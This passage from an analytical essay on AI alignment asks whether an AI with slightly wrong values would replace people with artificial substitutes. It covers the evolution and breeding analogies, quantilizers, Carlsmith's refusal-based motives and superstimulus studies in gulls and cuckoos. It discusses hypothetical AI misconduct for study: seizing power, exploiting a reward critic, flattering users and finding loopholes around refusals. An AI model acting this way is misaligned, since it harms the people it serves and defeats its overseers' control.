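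How much of it comes from the later stage is disputed. Zack Davis, a writer on alignment, takes up the question in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia argues that training on human feedback only steers a model that already imitates human thinking. Developers often penalise the model for straying far from what it would have written before this training, which rules out most bizarre ways of earning a high score. Doomimir replies that the results look good because developers selected the model for looking good to them.

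Simplicia's argument gives a reason to hope for a large realness weight. Most people would refuse to exchange their families for cheerful dolls, and human writing reflects this. A model whose motives came mainly from imitating that writing might refuse similar trades. The argument weakens as reinforcement makes up more of training, as it does in newer methods that reward chains of reasoning.

### How prominent the concept has to be

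A calculation, also invented for illustration, suggests how far an early concept could raise the realness weight. Suppose every partner an AI meets in training has the same ten features. One is being a person, and the other nine are behaviors such as saying thank you and asking interesting questions. Each partner earns the AI a reward of 1, which the AI predicts by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.

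Gradient descent that starts with all the weights at zero raises each weight in proportion to how strongly the model represents its feature. If the model represents all ten features equally strongly, being a person accounts for a tenth of the predicted reward. If it represents being a person *s* times as strongly as each of the other nine, that feature's share is *s*² / (*s*² + 9).

An artefact scores nothing for being a person, but its makers can give it more of the other nine features than a person has. The last column gives the multiple of a person's level of those features at which the two score the same. If the artefact exceeds that multiple, the AI prefers it to the person.

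| Strength of the concept "person" (*s*) | Its share of the score | Level at which an artefact draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 times |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 | 92% | 12.1 times |

The top row corresponds to early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, so it could not acquire any weight. The critics are right that a language model starts further down the table. But the weight is large only if the model represents the concept far more strongly than the features that accompany it. In the earlier example, the artefact's warmth was 5, which is 6.25 times a typical person's 0.8. For the person to score higher, the model would have to represent being a person about seven times as strongly as each of the other features.

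A real network is more complex than a weighted sum, and developers can choose data that separate the features. Still, the calculation shows that a concept being available is very different from it dominating. Pope and Carlsmith have good evidence that the concept is available. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data make human concepts more salient, so the disagreement is partly over how much more. Nobody has measured this for the concept of a person.

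### Whether the model's "person" is ours

The model's concept could also differ from the human one. A network may represent two outcomes almost identically when people would find them very different, so an AI whose values are nearly right by its own measure of similarity might still produce something terrible. Some alignment researchers think this is the real reason to fear small errors in an AI's values. In their view, nobody knows how to write down the human measure of similarity or check that a network has learned it.

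Optimists answer that neural networks are good at learning what people find similar. No simple formula captures which images or sounds people find alike, yet trained systems recognise objects and speech. Pessimists reply that a system can get very good at predicting images without grouping them as a person would. They also expect values to be harder to learn than objects, because people disagree more about values than about what a tree is, and because values also concern choices that nobody will ever face.

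The concept of a person seems less settled than that of a tree but more settled than that of values. A model that has read a great deal about people will probably agree with us about nearly everyone now alive. But people have not agreed on whether brain scans, simulated minds or heavily edited humans count as people, so a model cannot learn an agreed answer from their writing. An AI might therefore attach a very large realness weight to a concept of a person that includes simulated people. That would protect humanity from being replaced by dolls and chatbots, but not by simulations.

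The dialogue also discusses how exact the match must be. Doomimir supposes that people could survive only if the AI's goals were specified to 100 bits of precision, or about one part in 10³⁰ of the possibilities. He thinks current methods might supply a few of those bits, and compares them to training a crude text generator on Shakespeare in the hope of recovering his lost plays. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if the recovered play were only a good approximation. The answer depends on which value is being approximated. An AI that was slightly wrong about which jokes people enjoy would do little harm, but one slightly wrong about who counts as a person could exclude everybody now alive.

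### Breeding as a model of training

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training on human feedback, thinks breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. Breeders choose which traits to select for, while natural selection had no plan for what people should value. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that it would fail only once the humans it produced had abilities very far beyond ours.

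Dogs are an encouraging example. Over roughly ten thousand years with humans, they have developed a strong hormonal response to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves do. Dogs of many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

Even people who favour the comparison with dogs recognise that a doglike AI might replace humans with substitutes. A superintelligent dog might create owners who loved it and played with it more than any human could, and then neglect, alter or kill its existing humans. Breeders selected dogs for their behaviour towards the owners available, and no dog has ever been able to create other owners. The proposed remedy is to keep selecting for concern for humans as the dogs become more intelligent, rather than waiting until they are already brilliant.

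Developers have several advantages over breeders. Gradient descent can adjust every weight after each batch of examples, while a breeder must wait for a useful mutation. A language model can describe the ideal companion for a human in detail, but a dog's genome contains no such concept. Simplicia doubts that anybody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. Developers can also choose what to reward, whereas the human brain often rewards people for cheating or humiliating somebody. But training a model with gradient descent on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways, and human personalities do not usually change so much after a few recent rewards.

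A member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Christiano with the example of tigers. He presents the reply as his own but thinks it probably represents most of the institute's position. Deer and antelope have trouble telling orange from green, so tigers could evolve to be hidden from their prey while looking bright orange to humans. He expects AI training to do the same along every dimension that developers fail to check. He adds that dog breeders started with an animal whose other traits were mostly fixed, while an AI's inner workings are much less constrained. Even with that advantage, breeders could not produce the bulldogs and pugs they wanted without also giving them breathing problems.

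The tiger example leaves out the inductive bias of neural networks. Among functions that fit the training data, simpler ones correspond to more of the possible weight settings, so training tends to find them. Simplicia relies on this in the dialogue, so a pessimist needs a reason to think that a bad function is among the simplest. The staff member accepted that the bias towards simplicity was real and gave some hope, but he did not think it was strong enough to remove the problem. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have chosen the right training data.

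Simplicity does not clearly favour either a high or a low realness weight. "Be good to people" is a simpler rule than a long list of smiles, thanks and interesting questions, which supports the optimists. But "be good to whatever talks like a person" is just as short, and users interact with a chatbot mostly through text.

The dialogue attributes the jumble of human drives to the way natural selection works. It favours genes that spread, however they do it, so any drive that happened to work could survive. AI developers, by contrast, can supply billions of examples of exactly what they want. Simplicia also thinks evolution succeeded by a fairer standard, because it selected people who found mates, gathered food and made allies, and people do want those things. She thinks visiting aliens could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, whereas Soares finds only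 the faintest hints of ice cream in early human behaviour.

Doomimir accepts that training data can sometimes determine how a system behaves on inputs outside the data. The shortest program that correctly does a certain kind of arithmetic on every number up to a googol (10¹⁰⁰) will probably be right for larger numbers too. He denies that goals work the same way, citing breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that cannibalised larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer.

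Simplicia answers that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought about what the test rewards. A hen can outperform her neighbours by laying more eggs or by making them lay fewer, and the test rewards both. Simplicia's answer is sensible, but it demands a lot of developers. Someone who rewards an AI for warm conversations with users would have to notice that the AI could earn the reward equally well by caring about the users or by caring about the warmth itself.

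### Whether a breeder would notice

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case in criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers are trying to do the equivalent with AI. They can watch a model in a huge variety of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can shape it in fine detail, look partly inside it and train it away from a general desire for power.

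Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks that MacAskill misstates the book's argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and some examples of strange AI behaviour to argue that even a single training run has a complicated and poorly understood effect on preferences. Its bleak conclusion depends on the further premises that some of these complications are hard to spot and repair, and that some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, changed itself or built other AIs. MacAskill's list is about spotting and repairing faults, so Gillen thinks it addresses those further premises and not the evolution analogy.

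Other readers interpreted the chapter as MacAskill did. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* treats the step from ice cream to AI as the core of the case and calls it "barely justified". Another critic told Gillen that hardly anyone would arrive at his careful reading of a popular book that does not distinguish one training run from the whole development process. Gillen acknowledges that the chapter does not support the claim that complications are hard to repair. His defence keeps the analogy but uses it to establish less, so the argument depends mostly on premises that the chapter supports only briefly or not at all.

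Another complaint concerns sucralose, the calorie-free sweetener that the book uses as an example alongside ice cream. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that where food is plentiful, too many calories harm health and fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener brings people closer to evolution's supposed goal. The review adds that nobody wants unlimited sucralose. This matters for the realness weight because a limited appetite is like the cap on warmth in the earlier table, where a *k* of just over 0.2 was enough to protect a person if artefacts cost as much as people.

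A developer who acted like a breeder could notice in simple cases that the realness weight, *k*, is zero. Suppose the developer offers the AI a choice between a typical person and an artefact, with the same warmth values as before, 0.8 for the person and 1 for the artefact. If *k* is zero, the AI picks the artefact. The developer can penalise that choice and adjust the AI until it picks the person.

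Passing the test shows only that *k* is greater than 0.2. More generally, choosing a typical person over an artefact of warmth *w* shows that *k* is greater than *w* − 0.8. If the most appealing artefact anyone can build for the test has a warmth of 2, an AI with a *k* of 1.3 will pass every time. It will still prefer an artefact of warmth 5 when it can make one, because preferring the person would then require a *k* above 4.2. Developers could repeat the test with better artefacts as technology improves, much like breeding dogs for kindness as they grow cleverer. But they could only test with artefacts they could make, and a superintelligence could probably make better ones.

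People may also notice a fault and not fix it. Owners can hear pugs struggling to breathe, but people keep breeding them because they like flat faces. Similarly, a company might see that its chatbot flatters users but keep selecting for flattery because customers enjoy it.

Written scenarios can go further than physical tests because a developer can describe an artefact of any warmth without building it. A developer could describe thousands of perfect companions and reward the model each time it chose ordinary people instead. If the model's answers and its later actions came from the same preferences, this could push *k* very high. The chatbots that fed users' delusions are a reason to doubt that they would, because those chatbots gave sensible advice when asked about such people in the abstract.

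Some defenders of the evolution analogy think the comparison with breeding fails when an AI gains much more power. The ancestors of modern humans could do little to change their surroundings, but their descendants can remake them. An AI that went from answering questions to running the world would make a similar jump. Giving it power gradually would have the same flaw as letting Soares's dictator Bob practise on a town. Developers could also stage a fake opportunity to take over, but the AI would have to believe the opportunity was real.

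## The case that an AI need not pursue the peak of its preferences

Even if training fails and an AI likes some artefact better than any real person, it would not necessarily replace anyone. A man may think his neighbour's house would suit him better than his own and never consider taking it. The last premise of the argument for substitutes is that the AI brings about the outcome it most prefers. This is a claim about how the AI makes decisions, and critics reject it because a strange peak in its preferences does harm only if something searches for that peak and acts on what it finds.

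### Typical faces and maximal faces

In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, used computer-generated portraits to question the idea that human values are fragile. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet networks trained on photographs of people don't leave out the nose, and their portraits look like photographs of real people. Grace suggested that if a network can learn everything that matters about faces from examples, it might also learn what matters to people.

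Soares thought this was the wrong test. He would be impressed if the image that a network scored as most face-like, out of all possible images, looked human.

Grace and Soares had different uses of a network in mind. The portraits came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from photographs. Each part improves by competing with the other. After training, people feed the generator fresh random numbers, so each portrait is a sample from the range of faces it has learned. To find Soares's image, someone would have to search all possible images for the one that the discriminator, or another face detector, scores highest. Experimenters have run searches like this, but Grace's defenders doubted that the results would matter.

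They replied that nobody uses a face generator that way, because the result would be ugly. One of them proposed that "the most face-like image" more naturally means the face at the point the generator treats as most typical, where all its random inputs are set to zero. That face looks like an ordinary person. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. Training one with more computing power makes its pictures more realistic without pushing them towards an extreme version of a face.

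Soares's defenders replied that typical results are not enough for an AI that is supposed to achieve something. The most probable essay won't satisfy someone who wants an excellent one. They need a standard of quality that stays accurate when a writer tries very hard to score well by it, including with essays unlike any the judge has seen.

Other methods fall in between. A second network can steer a diffusion model by scoring how well each picture fits a description. With stronger steering, the pictures score higher but eventually stop looking natural. Some experimental planning systems work the same way, and stronger steering gives them plans that score better but are less realistic. Gentle steering is enough for faces because ordinary faces already score well. Being limited to gentle steering would be a greater handicap in a task whose best solution looks like nothing in the training data.

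Grace's example is good evidence that networks can learn something complicated without dropping an essential part, which counts against the fear that an AI would share every human value except, say, the love of novelty. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would not prefer substitutes for people, because a network that draws normal faces may still contain a detector that gives its highest score to something other than a normal face. An AI would rarely build artefacts to replace people if it went on treating them in the ways that were typical of its training, but it would build them as soon as it could if it scored every possible companion and chose the best.

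A language model starts out closer to Grace's generator, because it learns to continue text as people would. But a model that only imitates people will repeat their mistakes and miss plans that no person would think of. Developers who want more use reinforcement learning or have the model search through many candidate answers, and both bring it closer to a maximiser. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, an actor proposes actions and a critic scores them. If the critic stops learning while the actor continues, the actor can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. Optimists answer that developers can keep training both together, which works as long as somebody can identify and correct the critic's errors.

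### How hard the AI searches

Sampling and maximising are the two ends of a scale, and one formula covers both:

chance of an option ∝ base probability × exp(regard / β)

The base probability is how likely the AI would be to choose the option if it behaved as usual. The exponential function, exp, grows very quickly as its input rises. The larger β is, the less the AI's regard affects its choices. When β is very large, the AI behaves almost as usual, and when β is close to zero, it nearly always picks the option it likes best. The same formula describes the ideal result of training on human feedback with a penalty for straying from earlier behaviour, where β is the strength of the penalty.

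The numbers here are invented. Suppose the AI from the earlier example has a realness weight of 1, so its regard for a typical person is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Its regard for the purpose-built artefact is still 5. Suppose also that, under its usual behaviour, it is a million times less likely to replace the person with the artefact than to keep the person. The difference in regard is 3.2, so the formula multiplies the odds of replacement by exp(3.2 / β).

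| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Chance that the AI chooses the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.25 | 360,000 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 8.9 million | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10¹³ | almost certain |

The AI has the same preferences in every row, but it almost always keeps the person at a β of 1 and almost never does at 0.1. The two options are equally likely at a β of about 0.23. The change is abrupt because halving β squares the factor, so a developer who tested the AI at 0.5 would see little sign of what it would do at 0.2.

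A high β protects people less than the top row suggests if the AI makes the same choice many times. With a 1 in 41,000 chance each time, it would choose the artefact about 25 times in a million independent choices. A high β also protects people less as the option space grows. At a β of 1, the AI would be as likely to choose an artefact it regarded at about 15.6 as to choose the person, even with the same base odds of one in a million. An AI could therefore become dangerous by learning to make better artefacts, even if it didn't search any harder.

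*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse when arguing about optimisation. The first is that every wrongly specified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation. The second is that a single amount of optimisation is dangerous for every such goal. In the formula above, the first claim is true because a small enough β makes the artefact the likely choice, however slightly the AI prefers it. The second is false because, at any given β, a slight enough preference leaves the artefact very unlikely. Settling the dispute about real AIs therefore requires numbers for both the strength of the search and the size of the error, which nobody has.

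### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an AI that searches only up to a set limit. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action that, say, a person doing the job might take. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top ones whose base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. When *q* is 1, it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

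This procedure puts a ceiling on the risk. The quantilizer squeezes all its choices into a fraction *q* of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Give each action *a* a cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative. Then

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

If *q* is 0.01 and the base probability of replacing someone with an artefact is one in a million, the quantilizer will do it at most once in 10,000 choices. A more appealing artefact doesn't change this, because a quantilizer uses the score only to rank the options. Under the β formula, by contrast, raising the AI's regard for the artefact from 5 to 5,000 would make replacement practically certain. The quantilizer's bound also holds for every kind of harm, so nobody has to list in advance the ways the AI might hurt people.

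But the bound helps only if disasters are rare in the base distribution, because the quantilizer may make them up to 1/*q* times as likely. People occasionally do disastrous things, and a human engineer could build a powerful maximiser, which might score very well. The developers would also have to learn the base distribution from data and get the rare actions right. They could hardly check whether a model of human behaviour gives a certain disaster a chance of one in a million or one in a thousand. Some researchers also worry that a system learning to act like a human would instead learn to do whatever looks human to its evaluators.

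The bound weakens further if the AI quantilizes each step of a long plan separately, because the factors multiply. With a *q* of 0.1, a particular sequence of six steps can become up to a million times as likely as before. Replacing humanity would surely take more than six steps. The developers could instead apply the rule once to a whole plan, but the AI would then commit to that plan from the start.

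Quantilizing also limits performance. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 can do about as well as the best 1 per cent of what people would try. To reliably find a plan that a person would come up with once in a billion attempts, the AI needs a *q* of around one in a billion. The bound then allows it to choose, every time, a disaster that people would cause once in a million attempts. So the method suits work that a very good human could do, and a company that wants superhuman results has a reason to keep lowering *q*.

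### Refusing the act

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith proposes building AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, which does not depend on limiting their search. He accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would create a world worth roughly nothing to humans, so he argues that developers should not aim for an AI that people have to trust to pursue its goals that far. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI whose values are so exactly right that it could be trusted to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Carlsmith observes that even a perfect sovereign would take control away from people.

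He thinks this kind of safety will depend largely on action-focused motivation. An AI with such a motive against lying refuses any act that involves a lie, rather than trying to keep the number of lies in the world low. It would refuse to lie today even if its honesty would predictably lead it to tell five lies later.

The same difference matters for substitutes. An AI that aimed to minimise the number of people replaced by artefacts might take over the world to stop other AIs from replacing people. An AI that merely refused to replace people itself would not have that reason to take over.

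Carlsmith expects motives of this kind to survive small errors better than long-term goals do. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI may well be honest in the new situations that matter, just as two honest people can agree about everyday cases and disagree about far-fetched ones. He compares this to how a network can identify cats in unfamiliar photographs very reliably even though the image it would rate most cat-like is strange. Refusing harmful acts is like recognising cats, because the AI only has to sort acts into those it will do and those it won't.

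He also suggests that a motive can work as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then decides what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing they could say. Even an AI that did try to be as schmonest as possible would probably just behave oddly. Most long-term goals give an AI a use for money, weapons or computers, but searching for a certain kind of act would not automatically do so.

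Carlsmith knows of no good argument that a slight error in such motives usually leads to catastrophe. The familiar arguments are that the best future by a slightly wrong standard is nearly worthless by the right one, which leaves open whether an AI with a slightly wrong idea of harm would try to take over. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* too often treats proof that an AI will behave strangely in some cases as proof that it will behave disastrously in the cases that matter.

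The comparison with cats is incomplete, because photographs of cats aren't made to fool the network. An AI that also has a long-term goal will search for plans that serve the goal and pass the filter. If the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million and the AI considers ten million harmful plans, about ten will get through, and the AI needs only one. A low error rate on ordinary cases is then weak evidence that the filter is safe.

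### Ways around a refusal

In Carlsmith's view, one of the two biggest problems for his approach is what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. When a motive rules out one route to a goal, the AI takes the closest route that the motive allows. For example, if the AI won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. The problem would remain even if the AI had the scruples of a very good person, since there might be some scrupulous way to take over.

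Substitution offers many routes of this kind. An AI that refused to kill, force or deceive anybody could still offer people the artificial children of Simon Funk's novel. Each family would choose for itself, and humanity would still disappear. A high realness weight would count against this future, which contains no real people, but an aversion to killing would not. The AI might also decline to replace people itself but build a successor without its scruples, unless its motives also ruled out building one.

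The other main problem Carlsmith raises is how strong the aversion should be. He thinks an absolute ban would work badly, even though it sounds safest. Nearly every act has some tiny chance of causing harm, so an AI with an absolute ban on harm could become obsessed with reducing that chance and do nothing useful. With several absolute bans, it might also find that every available act broke one of them. He therefore favours aversions of limited strength.

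A limited aversion can be outweighed if the swap produces enough artefacts. In the β example, whose numbers are invented, the AI gains 3.2 by swapping a person for an artefact, so an aversion worth 10 would stop it. If the same resources could make 100 artefacts, and the AI added up its regard for all of them, it would gain 500 − 1.8 = 498.2, and the aversion would need to be about fifty times as strong. A limited aversion therefore has the same problem of scale as the realness weight, unless the AI's regard is also limited.

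Carlsmith would restrict what the AI is able to do, so that safety depends less on its motives. If an AI has only a few difficult routes to power, its filter needs to block only those. He hopes that developers can raise an AI's abilities while it has no real chance of taking over, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. This is much more plausible for AIs somewhat better than humans than for a superintelligence. Carlsmith says that relying on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, and that earlier AIs should help people find a way to avoid relying on this.

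A reader of his essay doubted that training would instil such refusals very deeply. In people, the reader argued, they develop from self-image and the wish for approval, which reward a person for thinking of themselves as decent. Developers mostly train AIs to get results, so a rule added to that training might only superficially constrain a planner with different goals. Training on results does push in this direction, but how far is an open question. The same training can also penalise results the AI gets by forbidden means, at least when somebody notices.

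### Where long-term goals might come from

An AI with no long-term goals would have little use for a world full of artefacts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have long-term goals because they expect training to produce a large and complicated mixture of preferences, at least one of which is likely to be open-ended, meaning that the AI can always satisfy it better with more matter and energy. They conclude that the mixture as a whole is open-ended. An AI might have all the praise and interesting conversation it wanted and still use the rest of the planet to satisfy its one open-ended preference further.

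Carlsmith questions both steps. An AI might have a few simple preferences rather than a large mixture. And an open-ended preference gives the AI some reason to take over the world, but its other motives may outweigh that reason. He says the decision depends on how much the AI wants what power would bring, how content it is without power, how strongly it objects to the means and how much it fears failure. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have practically no downside for the AI, in which case any benefit would be enough. That assumption is reasonable for a vastly superior AI with many easy routes to power. An AI that might fail, or that hated the only methods available, could leave its open-ended preference unsatisfied.

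Yudkowsky has also argued that a capable agent will come to act as if it were maximising one consistent score, because an agent that doesn't will waste resources. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader could charge them a small fee for each swap until they had the fruit they started with and less money. If powerful AIs avoid such losses, the argument goes, they will be maximisers, and a refusal that ignores consequences will look like a flaw to fix.

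Carlsmith replies that an AI can refuse to lie and still rank its options consistently every time it chooses. The lie it cares about changes over time, because it always cares about the one it could tell now. Any losses from this may be too small to matter. He says people who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from becoming immune to clever sequences of trades. His reply rebuts the claim that a capable AI must be a maximiser, but any training that rewarded success would still push against a refusal that regularly kept an AI from succeeding.

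Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that companies will give AIs long-term goals on purpose. A customer may want an AI to make money over ten years and to persist despite setbacks. He answers that ten years is still a limited period, and that such an AI could pursue the money only because it was told to. Its more basic motive would be to follow current instructions, including an instruction to stop. Many useful AIs, such as one that watches other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need no long-term goal. But he concedes that some AIs will need one, and that the goal will conflict with the constraints on it. An AI told to make money without breaking the law must forgo some profitable acts, so it always has something to gain from a loophole.

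### Whether the argument proves too much

The argument that an AI with a slightly wrong regard for people would replace them seems to apply to humans too. Nobody values a friend in exactly the way the friend would choose. People like their friends partly for being funny, attentive or good-looking, and a sufficiently powerful person could make someone funnier, more attentive and better-looking. Yet people don't usually dream of replacing their friends, and Hibbard said the same about his wife. The argument may therefore contain a mistake.

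Carlsmith develops the general form of this objection in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The case for expecting disaster from slightly wrong values relies on a pattern called extremal Goodhart. Two standards may agree closely over a limited range of options, but the agreement can break down over the much larger range that a powerful search covers. The best option by one standard may then be no better than a random one by the other. This reasoning is not specific to machines. *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* calls for a formal understanding of when altered values lead to a worthless world. Without one, it is difficult to say how different two sets of values must be before extremal Goodhart applies.

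Human moral theories seem to agree about ordinary cases and diverge at the extremes. Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares them to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end up on opposite sides of the map. Almost every theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, but taken to extremes, one recommends filling the universe with drugged rats and another recommends endless hymns. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with the endlessly repeated perfect experience that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If small differences in values are fatal, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a hostile AI would be. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that people can trust only themselves, and only at this moment, since a documentary or a bout of indigestion might slightly alter their values by tomorrow.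 He does not attribute this view to Yudkowsky or hold it himself.

One reply is that humans differ less from each other than AIs differ from humans. People have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and perhaps they would agree on what matters if they thought about it for long enough. Carlsmith calls the claim that they would agree a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He accepts that AIs are psychologically much further from us, which is a reason to worry about them more. But this makes the argument one about degree. Its defenders then have to show that an AI trained on human writing and human approval would still differ from us too much, and nobody has specified how much difference is too much.

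Another reply accepts the conclusion about humans. Laws, rivals and mutual dependence have always limited people's power, and no one has ever been able to redesign their friends or rearrange a galaxy, so ordinary kindness is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. On this view, the argument correctly shows that giving anyone unlimited power is dangerous. Carlsmith largely sympathizes with this reply, but he thinks a great many people would use such power far better than an AI with an arbitrary goal would.

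It also makes the problem partly one of power. People with different values live together because none of them can impose the future they like best, and a world of many AIs might work similarly. Carlsmith warns that this wouldn't protect humans if none of the AIs cared about them, since the AIs could share the world among themselves and leave humans out. A reader of his essay objected that adding people with different values is normally good for those already there, because newcomers trade and invent things. Another replied that this depends on most newcomers caring at least a little about others, and that a population of psychopaths would be a catastrophe. Both points fit an AI with learned regard for people better than an indifferent one, because it might at first treat people decently while living alongside them, yet still be unsafe if it had power over them.

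Another reply is that a woman who loves her husband usually wants, among other things, for him to get what he wants. If he doesn't want her to replace or redesign him, her own preferences count against doing so, however many options she has and however much their other values differ. Human affection would then be safer than the general argument predicts, because it includes this concern for the other person's wishes. An AI that learned to care about people without that concern could go wrong where human affection does not. The reader who suggested this thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the concern would survive long reflection in a well-chosen human.

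## What animals and people do when a substitute is on offer

Animals and people already encounter artificial substitutes, though these are cruder than a redesigned friend, which nobody has yet been able to make. Biologists have been offering such substitutes to animals for most of a century. The results show how easily an evolved response can transfer to an artefact and, in some cases, what limits the transfer.

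### The gull chick and the striped rod

A hungry herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 the biologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly looks like a gull. The rod became one of the best-known superstimuli, although Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the result statistically.

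In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) repeated the test with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. She hatched most of the chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. She showed the chicks one model at a time and counted their pecks for 30 seconds. In one experiment, 31 chicks averaged 21.7 pecks at the rod and 17.1 at a flat card model of an adult's head. In another, 22 chicks pecked the rod twice as often as the head. In a third, 22 chicks averaged 22.0 pecks at the rod and 20.1 at the head, a difference that could easily be chance. These chicks also saw several models that shared most of the rod's features, which Ross-Smith suspects excited them into pecking harder at everything.

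The second experiment also tested the rod's features separately by adding each one to the card head.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.0 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, almost exactly the rod's lead over the plain head. This looks very much like the weighted sums in the earlier examples, with no weight on being a gull. But in the third experiment, a head with a long, thin, red bill and no stripes got only 14.0 pecks, well below the plain head's 20.1, though adding up the features would have put it ahead.

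The chicks' preference for rods also has limits. Ross-Smith tested rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick on 54 chicks taken from nests. The chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and less at thinner or thicker ones. They preferred stripes 2 or 3 millimetres wide, but showed little preference between rods with three stripes and rods striped along their whole length.

It isn't clear what the rod is a substitute for. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill as a chick sees it from below, but Ross-Smith's model of the bill from that angle did no better than the ordinary head. She leans towards thinking the rod resembles food. Adult gulls bring their hatchlings soft prey such as ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks call to models resembling real heads but are mostly silent with rods, even while pecking them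 vigorously. If she is right, the chick may be trying to eat the rod rather than choosing a false parent over a true one. She could not rule out that the preference is instead an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

No chick in these tests had to choose between a rod and a living parent. The closest comparison is another of Ross-Smith's experiments, which used chicks that had spent some time in the nest. The youngest pecked keenly at flat models. Heavier chicks, which were presumably older, pecked less at these and more at solid models and real gull heads. She thinks this is probably because they had learned what their parents look like.

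Tinbergen's original figures on bill colour showed chicks pecking more at a black patch than a red one. He had presented the red model more often than the others, decided that this had distorted the result, and later adjusted his data. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports running both the experiment he had done and the one he later described but never carried out. Red was the favourite when chicks saw all the models equally often, but not when they saw red more often, so his correction was about right. Chicks also lost interest in the red model as they saw more of it, which shows that a superstimulus can wear out.

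### Cuckoos, bottles and giant eggs

A young common cuckoo throws its hosts' eggs or chicks out of the nest and grows up alone, and reed warblers feed it as much as they would feed a whole brood of their own. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how a single chick gets so much food. Its size is not enough, because the warblers brought less food to a lone blackbird or song thrush chick as big as a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker by the nest played the begging calls of a cuckoo or of a whole brood of reed warblers, the parents fed the lone chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. The cuckoo calls so fast that it sounds like several chicks, which makes up for having only one mouth to show.

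Warblers give a cuckoo chick about as much food as they would give one brood of their own, so its calls raise their effort only to a normal level, although people often describe the chick as irresistible. The warblers also don't reject their own young in its favor, because the cuckoo has already got rid of those young by the time the warblers start feeding it.

Many hosts defend themselves earlier, at the egg stage. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* describes African shrikes that reject eggs unlike their own, so the black cuckoo has come to lay good copies. Other hosts accept eggs that look nothing like theirs. Biologists disagree about why so few hosts recognise a strange chick. Hosts may not have had time to evolve the ability. Learning to recognise chicks might also backfire, because a bird that learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and raised a cuckoo that year, would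 reject its own chicks from then on. An AI that learned what a person is from simulated users would be in much the same position, liable to reject real people.

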